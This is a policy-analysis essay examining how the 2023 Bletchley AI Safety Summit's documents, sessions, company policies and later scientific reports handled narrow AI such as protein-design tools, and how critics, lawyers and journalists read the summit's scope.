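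| Narrow AI is beside the frontier, as in October | General expectations only | General expectations only |

The Declaration's general expectations apply however its sentence on narrow AI is read. The countries affirmed that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle", and they encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. That encouragement is not limited to frontier AI, and it fits a developer of a harmful design tool quite well, particularly as the countries mentioned preventing misuse as one of its purposes. But the countries only encouraged this transparency, and they asked only that it be "context-appropriate".

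Suppose a public university is about to release a new protein-design tool that leads its field and could help someone make a toxin. If the tool is part of the frontier, the university has a strong responsibility to test it for harmful capabilities. If it isn't, the countries only encourage the university to be open about how it plans to deal with such capabilities. Even if the tool is part of the frontier, the call for more transparency in the countries' agenda for frontier AI would not cover the university, because it is addressed to "private actors".

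The Declaration places the strong responsibility on actors who are "developing" frontier capabilities, which makes it more useful before a tool's release than after. The group that released the older molecule-design tool in 2020 may have moved on to other work years ago, so even the broadest reading of the Declaration might leave nobody to hold responsible for the tool.

For governments, the difference between the readings is smaller. They resolved to cooperate on the risks "most likely found in relation to frontier AI", a phrase loose enough to include a biological risk that comes partly from a narrow tool. Their agenda covers evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise, all of which officials could apply to a protein model whether or not they called it frontier AI. The Declaration allows this under any of the readings, but gives officials a reason to do it only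 under those that count narrow AI as frontier AI.

The British government's statements fit the reading that narrow AI is alongside the frontier rather than part of it. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, the government described the Declaration as "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI". It repeated that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility and did not mention narrow AI.

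Clifford was more direct in a question-and-answer piece published the week after the summit. He wanted more scrutiny of companies that build systems with potentially dangerous capabilities, and added, "Companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate." The two remarks conflict for a company whose only product is a dangerous design tool. He was answering a question about whether the government was discouraging start-ups, so he was probably thinking of ordinary small firms. Still, his wording would be odd if he believed the Declaration had just given some developers of narrow AI a special responsibility for safety.

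By February 2024 the UK government was making a case for binding rules on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose systems. It argued that those developers had the least clear legal responsibilities, while a narrow system was more likely to be covered by an existing regulator. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar argument in July 2023 for leaving narrow models out altogether. The government said its approach "might need to also allocate new responsibilities to developers of highly capable narrow systems" in the future, and promised to keep gathering evidence on whether such systems need different treatment.

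## What the summit's papers, talks and commissioned report did with narrow AI

The Declaration and the discussion paper mentioned narrow AI, but the programme, the summaries of the talks and the chair's closing statement did not. In the discussion paper, the government excluded narrow AI from the summit's scope just below a diagram that included some of it.

### The discussion paper's exclusion

Near the start of the discussion paper, the UK government defined frontier AI "for the purposes of the Summit" and reprinted the four-box diagram, which placed dangerous narrow AI in scope. Directly below the diagram, it wrote that the paper did not cover "powerful narrow AI systems", such as AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, because of its "limited focus".

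Strictly speaking, the two statements don't conflict, because the diagram shows what the summit would discuss and the sentence is about what the paper covers. But the government briefed people on only part of the agenda. The annexes deal with future risks of frontier AI, generative AI and scenarios for 2030, and none is devoted to specialised systems.

The government explained that it left these systems out because they "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks", which makes them narrow but has no bearing on whether they are dangerous. "Powerful" is also much broader than the diagram's "with dangerous capabilities". The government didn't need to explain leaving AlphaGo, which is powerful but harmless, out of a paper on risk, but it did need to explain leaving out a tool that could help design a toxin. It seems to have partly noticed this, since it brought AlphaFold back in its paragraph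 on biology.

The exclusion could not have changed the summit's scope, which the UK government had set a month earlier in the Introduction and which nothing in the paper withdrew. The government stated that the paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). The paper also did not represent the views of the eight outside experts who had commented on it, among them Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. Still, the government intended it as "a resource for all", and a delegate who relied on it would have arrived knowing a good deal about language models and very little about narrow AI.

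The paper does cite narrow systems as evidence that AI was improving quickly. The government listed eight notable achievements from 2022 and 2023, including making realistic pictures from text and discovering new algorithms for multiplying matrices. The algorithms came from AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system built for that kind of problem. The paper also has a series of pictures from 2014 to 2022 that shows how much image generators had improved. But the government left narrow systems out of its account of the risks, apart from the paragraph on biology and a few scattered examples.

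Excluding DALL·E 3 had less effect than it might seem, because the government noted that frontier models could increasingly generate images and included realistic deepfakes in its discussion of misuse. Delegates could therefore read about the harm from fake images, but only those made by frontier models.

### A programme about frontier AI

The UK government published the summit's programme on 16 October, the date on the draft communiqué. The draft included narrow AI as a source of risk alongside frontier AI, but the programme had no session on narrow AI.

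The first day had eight roundtables in two groups, "Understanding Frontier AI Risks" and "Improving Frontier AI Safety". All four titles in the first group contain "Frontier AI". Three titles in the second group mention only "AI", but the descriptions of those roundtables refer to frontier AI.

The diagram had used bioengineering as its example of dangerous narrow AI. Three weeks later, the only summit session with biosecurity in its description was the one on misuse, and the programme described it as a risk from "recent and next generation frontier AI models".

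### What the roundtable chairs reported

The UK government published summaries of all eight roundtables on 1 November, after discussing the main points with each chair. None mentions narrow AI, biological design tools or any specialised system by name. The table shows the closest reference in each summary.

| Roundtable | Chair | Closest approach to specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Biological and chemical weapons, but only in connection with GPT-4 and its equivalents |
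| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Frontier models that connect to other systems |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Decisions that people should not hand to AI |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Center | Tests that reflect how people use a model in the real world |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | None |
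| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | The application of AI in different fields |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | None |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | The size of a model, as a factor in whether to release it openly |

According to the summary of the misuse session, the latest frontier systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including "designing biological or chemical weapons". This was firmer than the discussion paper, where the government had just written that nobody knew whether frontier AI offered anything beyond a web search. "Designing" is also a surprising word to use about GPT-4, because in Sandbrink's account language models mainly explained and planned, while specialised tools did the designing. The summary's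 wording may just be loose, but it attributes to a general model the capability that made the narrow tools worrying.

The session's remedies were safeguards at frontier companies and government action to complement them, especially on testing. These would help if a terrorist relied mainly on a chatbot, but would do nothing about a protein-design model that a university had already put online for anyone to download.

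Yi Zeng's session came closest to the Introduction's argument about narrow AI as a tool for general AI. According to the session's summary, future models will be able to "connect to other systems and enhance their capabilities", in so many possible combinations that it is hard to foresee the results before release. The "other systems" could be protein models, but they could just as well be databases or web browsers. Participants wanted developers to test new frontier models rigorously in secure conditions. If the danger comes from combinations, developers also have to decide which tools to connect during the test, but the summary includes no advice on how to choose them.

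In the session on loss of control, the reasons for calm in 2023 all concerned general-purpose systems. Current AI needed prompting, usually failed when asked to plan towards a goal, and could do little in the physical world. The summary suggests that restrictions, or even a pause, might suit "some aspects of frontier AI development". But it also says, "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". That would cover an algorithm that sets prison terms or doses of medicine, although it seems unlikely that anyone was thinking about the summit's definition of narrow AI when they wrote it. The participants also wanted society to work out how to avoid overreliance, the gradual handover of control, which thousands of narrow systems could bring about without a frontier model.

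McLean's session raised model size in connection with open release. Size is a sensible rough guide for language models, because larger ones are generally more capable, but a poor one for biological tools. Many of these are small, and, as GovAI later argued, nobody knows how well computing power predicts their danger. A rule that allowed the open release of small models could let through narrow systems that the diagram put in scope.

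The summaries are too short to show what people did not discuss. Most list five to seven points from a conversation among ministers, executives and researchers, and somebody may well have brought up protein design. Its absence shows only that it was not among the points the chairs and the government thought worth recording.

### The chair's statement of 2 November

The UK government's closing statement as chair is much longer, but it doesn't mention narrow AI or biology either. It describes the first day's conversations as being about risks from frontier AI. The most concrete agreement of the second day was on state-led testing of "the next generation of models before they are released". The companies that agreed to support this testing attended as frontier developers, and nobody committed to testing a specialised tool.

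Some of the statement's proposals would nevertheless suit narrow AI. One was that governments might presume models dangerous, perhaps once they pass a certain capability threshold, until someone proves them safe. If the threshold were the ability to make a virus more transmissible, it would apply to both protein models and chatbots, and nobody would have to decide which of them was "frontier".

Another proposal was that any AI used in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch". Here the test is where people use a system, regardless of how capable or general it is. Software that balances a power grid has one job and could do enormous damage if it went wrong, yet it has no "dangerous capability" in the ordinary sense. The September diagram had no good place for such a system. (An infallible switch is a lot to ask of any engineer, and switching off the software that runs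 a grid may not be the safe option.)

The participants also noted military use of AI as a risk, though it was not a main subject, and the UK and others pointed to a separate summit on it that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted in February. All of these were ideas for later meetings. They suggest that the distinction between general and narrow AI became less important when people at Bletchley talked about thresholds and uses, but that conclusion is not in the statement.

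### Which companies the government asked for safety policies

Before the summit, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their AI safety policies. It lists seven that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a government press release from the same day, lists only six, leaving out Inflection.

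All seven developed large general-purpose models, and none mainly developed specialised tools. In the press release, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, said the summit had focused on frontier AI "very deliberately as these are the models which are most capable". He was talking about capability in general, but AlphaFold was the most capable model at the single task of predicting a protein's shape.

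AlphaFold's developer was one of the seven. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the technology secretary had asked about its approach to "safety and responsibility for frontier AI", and most of its answer is about large general models. But when it wanted examples of its existing practice, it turned several times to AlphaFold:

- It had consulted outside experts around the release of the AlphaFold Database, to understand risks that people had documented in similar models.
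- It had put AlphaFold through what it called a robust review before release.
- It had published an account of how it approached responsibility for the system.
- It had tracked how researchers used AlphaFold afterwards, and counted more than a million users of the database.

This is useful evidence that the practices the government was asking about could work for narrow AI. A company can review a protein model before release and monitor its effects afterward, much as it can with a chatbot. But Google DeepMind was describing its own conduct, and it mentioned tracking only AlphaFold's value to science, with an estimate that the database might save researchers trillions of dollars. It didn't report looking for misuse. The tests it was developing for dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity, were for its future frontier models.

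Google DeepMind also used "frontier" differently from the government. It meant the next generation of leading foundation models, which it expected to be far more capable than those of the day. By that definition, no frontier model was public in October 2023. Google DeepMind said such models might plausibly be able to "fine-tune and operate other high-risk AI systems". This is much the same danger as the Introduction's "tools for general AI", but described in terms of the general model rather than the tools it uses.

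The UK government published its companion guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, on the same day as the policies, and argued in it that safety policies should be "based on capabilities which are the key driver of risk". It defined dangerous capabilities as the abilities of "an AI system" to cause significant harm through misuse or accident. A design tool that could help someone make a toxin would have such a capability. But the guide was for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge", and the tool's developer would probably not be among them. Choosing the audience by who makes the best general models fits poorly with the argument that capability drives risk.

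The guide contains one practical measure on narrow tools. The UK government suggested that companies consider what new risks could arise when somebody combines their model with another model or tool, including one from a different developer. It also suggested a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins. For example, a company that followed this advice would have to consider what its chatbot could do with another developer's protein model before connecting them.

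This was more specific than anything in the roundtable summaries, but it works only when the developer of the general model controls the connection, not when a user connects two open models at home.

Later commitments came from the same kind of company. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of what the UK government called "their frontier AI models". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that four more had joined by December 2025 and that 12 companies had published policies. It describes the companies behind such policies as developers of large foundation models.

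### Who attended

The guest list was broader than the list of companies with safety policies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counts 34 technology companies among the 40 industry and related organisations, half of which were headquartered in the United States. The UK government's list includes some companies best known for specialised products, such as Darktrace (AI that detects intruders on computer networks), Helsing (military software) and Stability AI (image generators).

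No company whose main business was biology attended. The list has no drug-discovery firm, pharmaceutical company or supplier of synthetic DNA, although screening DNA orders was already one of the main proposals for reducing the danger from design tools. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose software had produced the 40,000 toxic molecules, was not there either.

Some organisations that had built biological tools did attend, but for other reasons. Google DeepMind had developed AlphaFold, and Salesforce researchers had developed ProGen2, one of Sandbrink's three examples of a biological design tool. The team behind RFDiffusion, another of the three, worked mainly at the University of Washington, which is not on the attendee list.

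People who understood the risk may also have attended. The 46 academic and civil-society organisations at the summit included RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose researchers later worked on the index of biological tools, and the University of Oxford, where Sandbrink was based. The government published the names of organisations but not individuals, so the list doesn't show whether any of them sent a specialist in biology. It does show that the makers of narrow biological tools had no representation of their own, although the summit's diagram named their field.

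### The report on the science

The summit's scope continued mainly through a scientific report. According to the UK government, all the countries present welcomed its plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The government commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. The report was meant to build a shared understanding of the capabilities and risks "associated with frontier AI". The government didn't mention narrow AI in the commission, although the countries had included it in the Declaration the day before.

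The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. Despite "advanced" in the title, its subject was general-purpose AI. The report explained that this kind of AI had progressed fastest and that researchers had studied its risks less. It acknowledged that narrow AI could also pose significant risks, and it used evidence about narrow AI in places. But it left its examples of those risks to other forums, including biased hiring, car crashes, harmful medical recommendations and autonomous weapons.

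Those are good reasons to leave out recruitment software and driverless cars, which regulators and researchers had been examining for years, but they are much weaker reasons to leave out biological tools. The number of biological tools was growing very quickly and there was little evidence about their dangers, which were both strong reasons to pay attention to them. Unlike the September diagram, the interim report's explanation for its scope did not separate low-risk narrow systems from dangerous ones.

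The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, kept the focus on general-purpose AI for much the same reasons. The February 2026 edition kept that focus and concentrated further on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The 2026 edition returned to specialised tools in its discussion of biological and chemical weapons, covering the tools' weaker safeguards and open release. Agents were starting to run such tools, which made it hard to assess the general models' risks in biology without discussing the tools as well.

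## How the scope was received

Critics began calling the summit too narrow in early September 2023, before the government had published the full scope. They made two different complaints, often together. The *harms complaint* was that the summit covered too few kinds of harm, because it dealt with terrorists and runaway AI but not discrimination or lost jobs. The *systems complaint* was that it covered too few kinds of system, because it dealt with the newest language models but not software that was already deciding who got a loan.

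Complaints about which systems the summit covered call for a different remedy from complaints about which harms it covered. Both the system and the harm had to be in scope, so a critic who wanted the summit to address predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them) had to win the argument for including each.

### Who made which complaint

Davies and Birtwistle (2023) made the two complaints under separate headings in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*. They wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, 18 days before the Introduction came out.

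They wanted "AI safety" to cover accidents, misuse, harms in the supply chain (such as poor working conditions) and structural harms (such as power concentrating in a few companies). Their examples of accidents were a self-driving car crashing and a system discriminating when it screens job applications. They warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every AI system that existed at the time.

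Critics argued that a system's risk depends on where people use it as well as on its capability. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting, particularly if nobody has tested it there. They also thought "frontier" was a poor target for regulation, since the frontier keeps moving and there was no agreed way to tell which models were at it.

Their colleague Andrew Strait had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" in July, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. He objected that the term let existing models escape regulation. His complaint was about which systems were covered, but the government could have met it by covering every general-purpose model then on the market, without adding any narrow AI.

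Other critics were mostly concerned with harms:

- Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the risks to creators' intellectual property as other priorities.
- Labour's shadow technology ministers objected that the summit was ignoring job security, disinformation and biased models, according to UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China*.
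- Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked in a speech on the summit's first day whether losing a healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for the older person who lost it. CSIS treats this as a diplomatic version of what many sceptics were saying.

Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, wanted Britain to improve people's skills, strengthen its regulators and pass meaningful legislation, and complained that such policies were not being discussed (Neff 2023, *AI Safety Summit Diary*).

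The best-known criticism was an open letter to Sunak on 30 October from more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and several trade union confederations among the signatories. They contrasted "speculation" about the remote risks of frontier AI with being fired by an algorithm, unfairly profiled for a loan, or subjected to biometric surveillance or predictive policing.

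Most of the software behind those examples is narrow AI, so the signatories could easily have objected to which systems the summit covered. They concentrated instead on harms and on who took part. They asked for the communities most exposed to AI to have an "equal seat at the table", and did not ask the government to change its categories of AI.

In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that tracks automated decisions, argued that by choosing frontier risks for its summit, the government was giving more attention to people who already had plenty of it. People who face automated decisions about welfare, credit or policing can do little to challenge them, he argued, while catastrophic risks already appealed to journalists, and the organisations that studied those risks often had links to wealthy technology companies. He compared the €113 million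 that technology companies had spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year that a leading philanthropic fund spent on advocacy for rights and democracy.

Marsh accepted that governments should pay attention to speculative threats to national security, but he argued that they can act as a counterweight and that Britain had chosen not to.

### Why dangerous narrow AI did not answer them

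The Introduction nominally met part of the critics' request. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for a wide variety of AI systems to be covered, and less than three weeks later the government added one type to the summit's scope. The institute responded on social media that the focus on frontier AI still risked overlooking many important harms.

The government had added narrow systems that might help someone build a weapon, which none of these critics had asked for. The systems in their examples, which sift job applicants, assess welfare claims or direct the police, stayed in the diagram's "low-risk" box. Even the self-driving car, which is narrow and can kill people, was probably outside the scope, because an ordinary crash is neither misuse by a terrorist nor what the government meant by loss of control.

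The people who called the summit's scope narrow mostly wanted it to cover additional narrow AI, of a different kind from what the government had included.

Davies and Birtwistle thought the choice between present and future harms "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and clearer accountability would help with many risks. Marsh likewise hoped that the summit's agreement on government testing could support the EU's AI Act. This is partly true, but the overlap between the two kinds of work is limited. Testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen doesn't show whether a welfare algorithm wrongly cuts off disabled claimants. A shared institution could do both if its remit included present harms.

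### The case for a tight scope

Defenders of the scope answered the complaint about present harms by pointing to other forums. Viscount Camrose, the junior minister for AI, told UKTN that frontier risks were "a piece of a puzzle" and that Britain should not add to "an already crowded space". He said the government was still working on those harms elsewhere.

Camrose's answer was weak on domestic regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle, replied that the government's white paper on AI regulation "makes no regulatory changes". His answer was stronger internationally, because the EU was finishing an AI Act that would impose standards on high-risk uses such as welfare and transport. Marsh praised the Act's approach but criticised its loopholes. The Act would, however, offer little direct help to benefits claimants in Britain.

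The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, answered the argument about attention by saying that nobody had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier" in global discussions. Marsh, who quotes her, replied that plenty of well-funded organisations worked on frontier risks. Both may have been right, since Donelan seems to have meant talks between governments, while Marsh was counting research groups and companies. According to CSIS, the existing diplomatic forums mostly dealt with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies, which supports Donelan's claim but doesn't address Marsh's concern about who gets heard.

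In a briefing published three days before the letter appeared, Caetano and Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, answered "No" to the question of whether the risks were speculative. They argued that more computing power automatically makes models more capable, while safety takes further research, so the gap between capability and safety tends to grow. They added that a catastrophe would also deprive society of AI's benefits, much as Chernobyl and Fukushima had set back nuclear power.

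However, they overstated the evidence when they wrote that existing frontier models were "proven" to be able to help non-experts cause a pandemic. In its discussion paper that week, the British government could not tell whether frontier AI offered anything beyond a web search. In October 2023 it was fair to call claims about the size of the danger "speculation", but that was not a good reason to avoid investigating the danger. Later studies have strengthened the evidence but have not settled the question.

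Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who welcomed the Declaration, gave the best reply to the complaint about which systems the summit covered. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he called it "exceptionally challenging" to guarantee the safety of a system that can take many kinds of action in open-ended surroundings. His argument, like a similar one by Anderljung and colleagues, gives even someone who doubts the catastrophic forecasts a reason to single out general systems.

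This argument doesn't refute Davies and Birtwistle, because a system that is easy to test can still do a great deal of harm if nobody tests it. Ó hÉigeartaigh defended the focus on frontier AI but accepted much of the complaint about harms. He warned that the focus "must not detract" from work on the harms of systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable communities.

Davies and Birtwistle's point about regulation applied less to a summit, which only had to choose a subject for two days of discussion. It became more important once the Declaration gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility", because someone then had to identify those developers.

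Camrose said that Bletchley Park's small size "forced us into" inviting fewer people than the government would have liked, though this does not explain who was chosen. The attendee list had slightly more academic and civil-society organisations than industry ones, so "dominated by Big Tech" was an exaggeration if it referred to numbers. The unions and campaigners behind the letter still had good reason to feel excluded.

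Commentators responded differently to the suspicion, raised in the letter, that companies were shaping their own rules. Caetano and Simpson-Young thought some company influence was desirable because the developers knew their models best, but they agreed that it could lead to rules that suited the companies, so they wanted the summit to discuss legal liability. UKTN's guest article *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) was more trusting, and praised AI executives for being open about dangers in a way that tobacco executives had not been. But a company can be open about a distant danger and still prefer rules about that danger to rules about the product it sells now.

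The disagreement was milder in person, at least according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which had people at both the summit and the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around it. CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* describes more agreement than disagreement, and a sense that risks from both frontier and less advanced systems mattered. It also mentions "some confusion" about what the government meant by frontier AI.

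### How the wording was reported

That confusion extended to narrow AI. What a reader learned about it depended largely on which official document a lawyer or journalist had used.

The law firm Cooley gave the most accurate account before the summit. In *UK AI Safety Summit 2023* (30 October 2023), its lawyers told clients the summit would cover two types of AI, frontier and narrow, and gave the example of bioengineering models that could help someone develop bioweapons. They added that the focal point was "clearly frontier AI". This matches the Introduction and its diagram.

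Cooley's alert after the summit defines frontier AI in a note that leaves out narrow AI. The note includes the phrase "including foundation models", which is in the Declaration's sentence but not in the Introduction's definition. Judging only from the wording, Cooley seems to have combined the two texts and dropped the Declaration's words about narrow AI, which were set between dashes.

Allen & Overy, another law firm, said outright that narrow AI was excluded. In *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown wrote that the government's discussion paper removed systems such as DALL·E 3 "from the summit scope" because they could not perform as wide a variety of tasks. This misreads the paper, in which the government gave almost word for word the same reason for limiting the scope of the paper, not the summit. The two lawyers wrote after the countries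 had published the Declaration, and they discussed parts of it but not its mention of narrow AI.

Wiggin's *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023) also followed the discussion paper and contrasted frontier AI with narrow AI, such as a chess program. Unlike Allen & Overy, Wiggin said nothing false about the summit's scope, but a client would probably have concluded that narrow AI was outside the scope.

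Michael Frank's commentary for CSIS calls the British government "precise" in limiting the scope to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. He cites no source for that description, which may come from the Introduction's glossary, where frontier models are "most often foundation models", or from the Declaration's mention of foundation models. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) similarly describes frontier AI as cutting-edge foundation models. Both are reasonable short descriptions of frontier AI, but only Frank presents his as the summit's scope, and he is generous in calling the government "precise" about it.

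Lawyers at Bristows used the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues to explain the summit, and correctly noted that the paper left out narrow models. But a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the summit left them out too.

Some firms only repeated the official wording. Burges Salmon quoted the September sentence on scope, including narrow AI, in an article that otherwise described the summit as being about powerful frontier systems. Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety* introduced the Declaration as an agreement about the risks of frontier AI, then quoted in full the sentence that mentions narrow AI, without comment. Neither firm told its clients whether the scope had any implications for companies that made specialised tools.

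Others described narrow systems as frontier AI, apparently without noticing. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* gave image generators as an example of frontier AI, and an interview published by the Royal Academy of Engineering listed DeepMind's work on protein folding among frontier AI's benefits. The government had classed both DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold as narrow. Either description might fit the Declaration, which appears to include narrow AI in the frontier, but people were more likely using "frontier" loosely to mean impressive recent AI.

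Ministers had encouraged the simpler account given by journalists who left out narrow AI. A week before the summit, Donelan told an audience of technology companies that its focus on "frontier models" set it apart from earlier events, according to City AM's *AI summit could happen twice a year*.

### A clause that almost nobody used

Hardly anyone seems to have praised the wording on narrow AI, criticised it or relied on it for an argument in English-language commentary from law firms, think tanks, campaigners and the technology press. Somebody may still have discussed the clause in Parliament, in one of the many ministerial talks that autumn or in a long paper on biosecurity.

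Biosecurity specialists had the most to gain from the inclusion of narrow AI in the summit's scope. Cassidy Nelson, head of biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), spoke that week about the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology, but on a panel at the AI Fringe rather than at the summit. In its reflections on the summit, CLTR praised the Declaration for recognising a wide range of risks but did not mention narrow AI.

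Nelson and her colleagues later made an argument that the clause could have supported. Smith and colleagues told the British government that biological tools were narrow and specialised, so they would probably need different measures from frontier models. They wanted the new AI Safety Institute to review the scientific literature regularly and consult experts, the government to fund research on technical safeguards, and officials to write guidelines for developers. In the published summary, they argue from the risks of the tools, not from anything agreed at Bletchley.

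The clause might not have helped the specialists much. The Declaration's main demand on frontier developers was for safety testing and evaluations, and Smith and colleagues did not think evaluations were yet a practical way to assess biological tools. Even if everyone had agreed that these tools belonged to the frontier, the specialists would still have had to argue for something other than evaluations.

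Later warnings about such tools have also been based on what the systems can do. NTI's *AI x Bio Statement* (2025) raises concern about models that can already design toxins and might one day design whole viral or bacterial genomes. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 is about agents that operate biological tools.

The US government had meanwhile found a more usable way to single out narrow models. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced just before the summit, required developers to report models that used more than a set amount of computing power. Frank notes that this threshold was lower for models working mainly with biological sequence data than for any others. Computing power is an imperfect measure of biological danger, but developers could at least check whether the rule applied to them, which they could not do with the term "relevant specific narrow AI".

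The Centre for Future Generations came nearest to criticising that vagueness. In recommendations for the summit in South Korea, it observed that the Declaration's signatories had not agreed on criteria for identifying high-risk AI. It proposed treating any model trained with at least 10^25 operations as high-risk. That threshold would have made clear which general models counted as high-risk, but it would have missed many biological tools.

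By 2025 people mostly remembered Bletchley as a summit about frontier AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the summit as recognising what frontier models were becoming able to do, and Courtney Lang told Lawfare that it had focused on the risks of frontier systems. In July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues looked back over British policy and described the Declaration as the first major one on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. No retrospective from 2026 appears to have returned to the clause on narrow AI.

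The 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues on the future of the summits comes closest to endorsing the scope. Its definition of advanced AI includes specialised systems and, unlike the Declaration's sentence, clearly applies the same standard to them as to general ones.
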